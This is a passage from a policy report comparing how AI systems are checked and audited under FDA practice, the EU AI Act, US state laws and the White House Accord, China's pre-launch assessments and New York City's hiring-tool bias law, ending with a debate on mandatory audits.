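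This evidence often doesn't include a trial in patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. It found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), and randomised trials for only 22. Manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished evidence, but hospitals can't use it to judge whether a device suits their patients.

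Some products also fall outside the rules. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model without FDA authorisation. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves, but it has been hard to determine which software qualifies.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

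A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the Act lists such uses in areas including hiring, education, credit and policing. For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and enters the system in an EU database. The full technical file stays private unless an authority asks for it.

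Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception on the list of high-risk uses. Their providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as meeting the Act's requirements. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and many medical devices, goes through the approval procedure for that product. EU law treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device that needs a notified body. A triage tool for emergency patients may therefore need one, even though its place on the high-risk list alone would let its provider assess it without outside help.

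These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready, and the dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The maximum fine for breaching the duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

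The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine developers up to the same 3% or €15 million. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

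A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law, asks for qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model for severe risks. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the developer should give outside researchers free access for testing and not sue those who act in good faith. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

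### US laws, bills and the White House Accord

The US had no federal statute on frontier AI in July 2026, so the states acted first. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI models. The table compares the main US measures.

| Measure | Who is covered | Who checks | Against what standard | What is published | Penalty |
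| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The law's rules on safety frameworks, and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per repeat violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | No outside auditor, but state officials receive the developer's reports | The developer's own framework | The framework and a report on each new model | The same as in Illinois |
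| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | A state agency | Criteria due by January 2028 | The criteria | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit", from 2029 | The same agency | Rules on independence and reporting | A register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | No set testing method | Reports go to a board committee | None |

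The Illinois audit has strong rules on independence and access. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other or agreeing to payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. But the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

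The standard is weaker because the developer writes the framework. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, such as testing every model for help with biological weapons. If the company promised only a brief test, the auditor can recommend improvements, but the company may still be in compliance. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the law as part of a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. This describes the audit fairly, though a process can work as written and still be inadequate.

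The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so the audit need not examine bias or ordinary medical errors. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the largest Illinois penalty for one repeat violation would be $3 million, while the EU maximum would be $600 million.

California is trying to establish a profession of auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 explicitly lets developers operate without an audit, according to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state must publish its criteria for designating auditors by the day the Illinois audits begin, and the register comes a year later. The official digest of the register law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions a ban on auditors seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the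 ban until 12 months after the audit.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal checks. A bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license the auditing organisations that large developers hire, according to DLA Piper. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would instead have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that release advanced systems without taking part.

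The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to police themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Signatories agree to four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so two companies could meet it with assessments of very different quality. She is right about this gap, though her company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

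### China's checks before launch

China requires checks on generative AI services that could influence public opinion before companies offer them to the public. The provider carries out a security assessment with its own staff or an outside firm, then files it with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the file and can test the service themselves.

The technical requirements from February 2024 were unusually specific. Providers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, which discouraged providers from making it refuse everything. A similar national standard replaced these requirements in November 2025. The authorities publish lists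 of approved services but not their test results. They can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws allow fines.

A provider that writes its own questions can still write easy ones, although officials' own tests limit this. How well a compulsory check serves the public also depends on the standard it applies. Much of this assessment measures political acceptability, because the first group of risks concerns breaches of "core socialist values".

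### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to help choose people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must audit each tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

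The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The law also does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability.

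For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the employers knew how many used a covered tool. Compliance with the audit rule would be 100% if only those 18 did, but 10% if 180 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

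The city's definition made this possible. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules limit the second case to tools whose output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer could say that a recruiter considers the score alongside other information, and decide for itself that the law does not apply.

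Employers' discretion may also have made the published results look better. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% did not reach the right department. They also checked 32 companies in which the department had found one case of non-compliance, and found at least 17 potential cases.

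Complaints were a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Employers also did not have to register their tools or send their audits to the city, so officials had no list of missing audits. Low fines were probably a smaller problem. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1,500 for each one after the first, so an employer's fines could exceed $500,000 a year if the city detected and pursued the violations.

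Illinois avoids much of this problem. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for interpretation, and the Senate's version of the bill requires large developers to register with the state, which publishes a list of them. An official can compare that list with the published audits. The EU Act is closer to New York's approach for some listed uses, because a provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk. Providers can't do this for systems that profile people, which should keep most tools that rank job applicants within the rules.

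### The debate on mandatory audits

A developer that volunteers for a thorough audit takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid. A law that requires every developer to be audited removes this disadvantage. It also prevents a developer from skipping the next year's audit after a harsh report, though in Illinois the developer can still switch auditors.

Opponents argue that the methods are not ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but accepts that it is still "notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure" what assessors intend. A law that named today's benchmarks could lead companies to spend years improving their scores on faulty tests.

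Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to check facts they can already establish, such as whether a company ran its promised tests and how quickly staff responded to alerts. They can also leave technical methods to standards that an agency updates, as California does. But an audit limited to procedures can become the kind of paperwork that failed to protect the Nimrod's crew, so auditors should also repeat some of the company's tests and report where the methods are too weak to support a conclusion.

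The cost objection is strongest for small companies. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. A revenue threshold protects the start-up, but it also exempts small companies whose products could do serious harm. A law could require those companies to get a cheaper audit that covers one use instead of the whole company. Several customers could also share an audit of the same product if it covered how each of them uses the product.

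Rules for auditors can exclude small firms too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier version of the state's auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split that cost equally in fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a university group, so the state may need to charge smaller auditors less or pay part of the cost itself.

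Some critics fear that companies will use a favourable audit to escape responsibility for harm. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but the final law does not. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can consider what the auditor examined and still find the developer liable.

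This compromise protects people who are harmed, but it weakens the incentive to take part. A developer with no duty to hire an auditor and no firm legal protection for doing so may decide that an audit is not worth the cost. California could offer more protection only by making it harder for people harmed by an audited system to win compensation. A mandate like the one in Illinois avoids that trade-off because the developer has to pay for the audit whether or not it helps in court.
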